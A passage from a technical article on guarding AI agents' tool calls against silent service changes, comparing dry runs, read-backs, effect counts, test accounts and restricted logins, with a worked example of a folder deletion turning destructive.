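```

If the service returns the completed request before acting on it, the host can compare it with what it expected and stop before anyone gets an email. Because the service fills in the values itself, the reply can reveal a new default or a new field unknown to the caller. It reveals a change in what an existing field means only if it also lists the request's effects. For example, if the handler now applies `start` to a whole series, the completed request looks normal, but a line such as "52 events will move" would expose the change.

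Kubernetes comes close to this for its own settings. A server-side dry run sends the request through the normal checks, fills in defaults and returns the resulting object without storing it. Operators can attach programs that run on each request, and Kubernetes rejects the dry run if one of them has side effects that can't be switched off. But Kubernetes does much of its work after it stores an object. If the object requests a load balancer from a cloud company, the dry run doesn't order one, and the reply doesn't include the load balancer's price or any message that other software would send about it.

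Terraform, a program that sets up cloud resources from written descriptions, has a command called `plan` that compares the description with the existing resources and lists what Terraform would create, change or destroy. The list includes defaults set by Terraform's plugin for a cloud service. When the service itself sets the default, the plan usually shows "known after apply" instead of the value, so a silent change to that default would not be visible. Plans are good at exposing deletions, including those that happen because an edit forces Terraform to destroy a resource and build a new one, but they don't list side effects such as emails.

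Stripe can preview an invoice's lines and total, and a host can compare the total with the expected amount. The preview doesn't list the emails that Stripe may send with the invoice. It is also a separate request, designed mainly for subscriptions, and follows its own rules. The preview includes pending charges, while a request to create an invoice now leaves them out by default, so a business could approve a preview with a $150 fee and then issue an invoice without the fee.

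None of the three previews covers notifications. A useful dry run for a calendar service would also have to list the people the service would contact.

A dry run also requires an extra call for every action, and its result applies only to the server that answered it. During a gradual update, the real call may reach a server running a different release. Some servers ignore fields they don't know, so a developer should try a `dry_run` field on a disposable object before relying on it.

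### Reading the result back

After a call, the host can fetch the affected object and compare it with what the user wanted. This can still prevent harm, because the harm often comes one step after the call. For example, an agent asked to create a private repository can check its visibility before uploading any files. If the repository is public, the agent stops, and only the repository's name has been exposed.

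Other services allow the same pause. An advertiser can create an ad in a paused state, and Stripe creates an invoice as a draft before finalising it. An agent can then check the ad's audience or the invoice's total before going further. This check can catch any of the three kinds of change, provided the effect is visible in the created object.

The host should fetch the object before and after an update and compare every field. Suppose an agent sends `"guests": null` while renaming a meeting, and the handler now treats `null` as an instruction to delete. A host that checked only the title would miss the deletion. A full comparison would show that the guests, Ana and Ben, had been removed, and the host could add them back, although both might already have received a cancellation.

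A read-back can't show effects that aren't recorded in the object. For example, the meeting record contains the new time whether or not the service emailed anyone. Some services also answer reads from a copy that is a few seconds out of date, so a host that checks immediately may find the old values and raise a false alarm.

### Counting emails and charges

When an effect leaves the object unchanged, the host can compare how many times the agent requested it with how many times it happened. If an agent has made 100 calendar updates and requested notifications for five of them, the service should have notified the guests of five meetings. If it has notified the guests of all 100, something has changed, and the host can detect this without knowing which field or release is responsible.

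Let *u* be the share of calls that now have an unwanted effect, and suppose the host compares totals after every *b* calls. The number of unwanted effects in the first batch is then about

***u* × *b***

In the calendar example, *u* is 0.95. A host that checks only after all 1,000 updates finds 950 unwanted notifications. If it checks after every 20 updates, it can stop at about 19 unwanted notifications, and if it checks after each update, it can stop after the first. With forty guests at that meeting, the first mistake still sends forty emails.

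The host also needs a source for the counts. A payment company's ledger can supply the count of charges, and a company's own mail server can count the messages it sends. The calendar provider's servers usually send invitations, so the company may have no outgoing message to count.

A limit that someone else enforces is stronger than a count. If the agent pays with a card limited to $200, the bank declines any charge that would exceed the limit, whatever the merchant's defaults are. Few services offer a similar limit on emails or deletions.

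### Test accounts that receive the effect

A company can detect the change by adding an address it controls to a test meeting. Every hour, the agent's software moves that meeting using the same arguments it uses for real ones, and an alarm goes off if an email arrives. If the agent makes 60 real updates an hour and the change can happen at any moment, about 30 updates will go out on average before the next test reveals it. Testing every ten minutes would reduce that to five.

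Staged rollouts weaken this check, because a test account may still have the old default when live accounts have the new one. Suppose a provider switches accounts one at a time in random order, and a company has *n* test accounts and *m* live ones. Each account is equally likely to be first, so the chance that the change reaches a test account before any live one is

***n* / (*n* + *m*)**

For an agency with five test accounts and 20 live clients, that is 20 percent. Running the test meeting inside each live account avoids the problem, but it puts a strange recurring meeting in every client's calendar.

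Reading back, counting and testing all detect a change by its effects, so at least one effect has to happen first. This is harmless in a test account, but in a live one the first mistaken email or charge goes through before the check can prevent another. A refund can reverse a mistaken charge, but a company can't take back an email that someone has read or recover every copy of a published file.

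### Which check catches which change

The entries below assume that the developer has set up each check properly:

| Check | New default | New field | New reading by the handler or context | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit values | Yes, if the handler reads the field | No | No | Someone has to choose the values |
| Closed field list | No | Yes, if the host's schema includes it | No | A review for each new field |
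| Fixed version | Yes, if the provider leaves old versions alone | Same condition | Same condition, and not for changes in context | Old flaws remain |
| Schema comparison | Only if the published default changes | Yes, though many tools rate it harmless | No | Little, once automated |
| Definition hash | Only if the published text changes | Yes, if published | No | Many approvals |
| Snapshots before an upgrade | Yes, within the software tested | Yes, within the software tested | Only if a recorded request or reply changes | Writing and running tests |
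| Dry run | Yes, if it returns completed values | Yes, if it returns completed values | Only if it lists effects | One extra call per action |
| Read-back | After the call, if the object shows it | After the call, if the object shows it | After the call, if the object shows it | One or two extra calls |
| Effect counts | After the first effect | After the first effect | After the first effect | A reliable source of counts |
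| Test account | Yes, if the change reaches it first | Yes, if the change reaches it first | Yes, if the test resembles real use | Regular test calls |

Checks made before an agent sends a request are mostly poor at detecting that the service now interprets it differently. Most checks that can detect this do so only after the change has had an effect. The main exception is a dry run that lists what the request would do, but the service has to provide it.

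### One call that deletes a folder

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete a folder of 12 old drafts from an invented storage service. The model writes:

```
delete_folder
{ "folder_id": "f_17" }
```

Until now, the service has moved deleted folders to a bin for 30 days. Any of three changes could make the same call destructive. The default for `permanent` could change from "no" to "yes". The service could add a field, `include_linked`, that defaults to "yes" and makes the call also delete the files that the folder's shortcuts point to. Or, if `f_17` is a shortcut to a shared folder, the handler could start deleting the shared folder instead of the shortcut.

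Explicitly setting `permanent: false` protects against the first change, once the developer has confirmed on two test folders that the service reads the field. A closed list of fields stops the tool when `include_linked` appears in its schema. If the storage company adds that field only behind the tool server, the list won't catch it and the linked files are at risk.

Neither precaution helps with the shortcut. The agent can instead list the folder's contents, which gives it an expected count of 12, and then request a dry run. If the dry run shows that 4,300 files would be deleted, the host stops the call. If the service has no dry run, deleting a test folder daily might reveal the change, but only if the test's author thought to reach the folder through a shortcut.

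After the real call, the host checks that the bin contains 12 files. If the bin is empty, the host can stop the agent from deleting the next folder, but the files are already gone. Copying the 12 drafts beforehand would take little work and would protect them from permanent deletion. It would not save the 4,300 shared files, because the agent had no reason to copy them.

The remaining protection is to limit what the agent's login can do. If the storage company lets a customer create a login that can move files to the bin only from the user's own folders, and cannot erase any files, the service should refuse the erasure under all three changes. The user would have to empty the bin by hand, and the limit would last only as long as the company did not change what that permission means.
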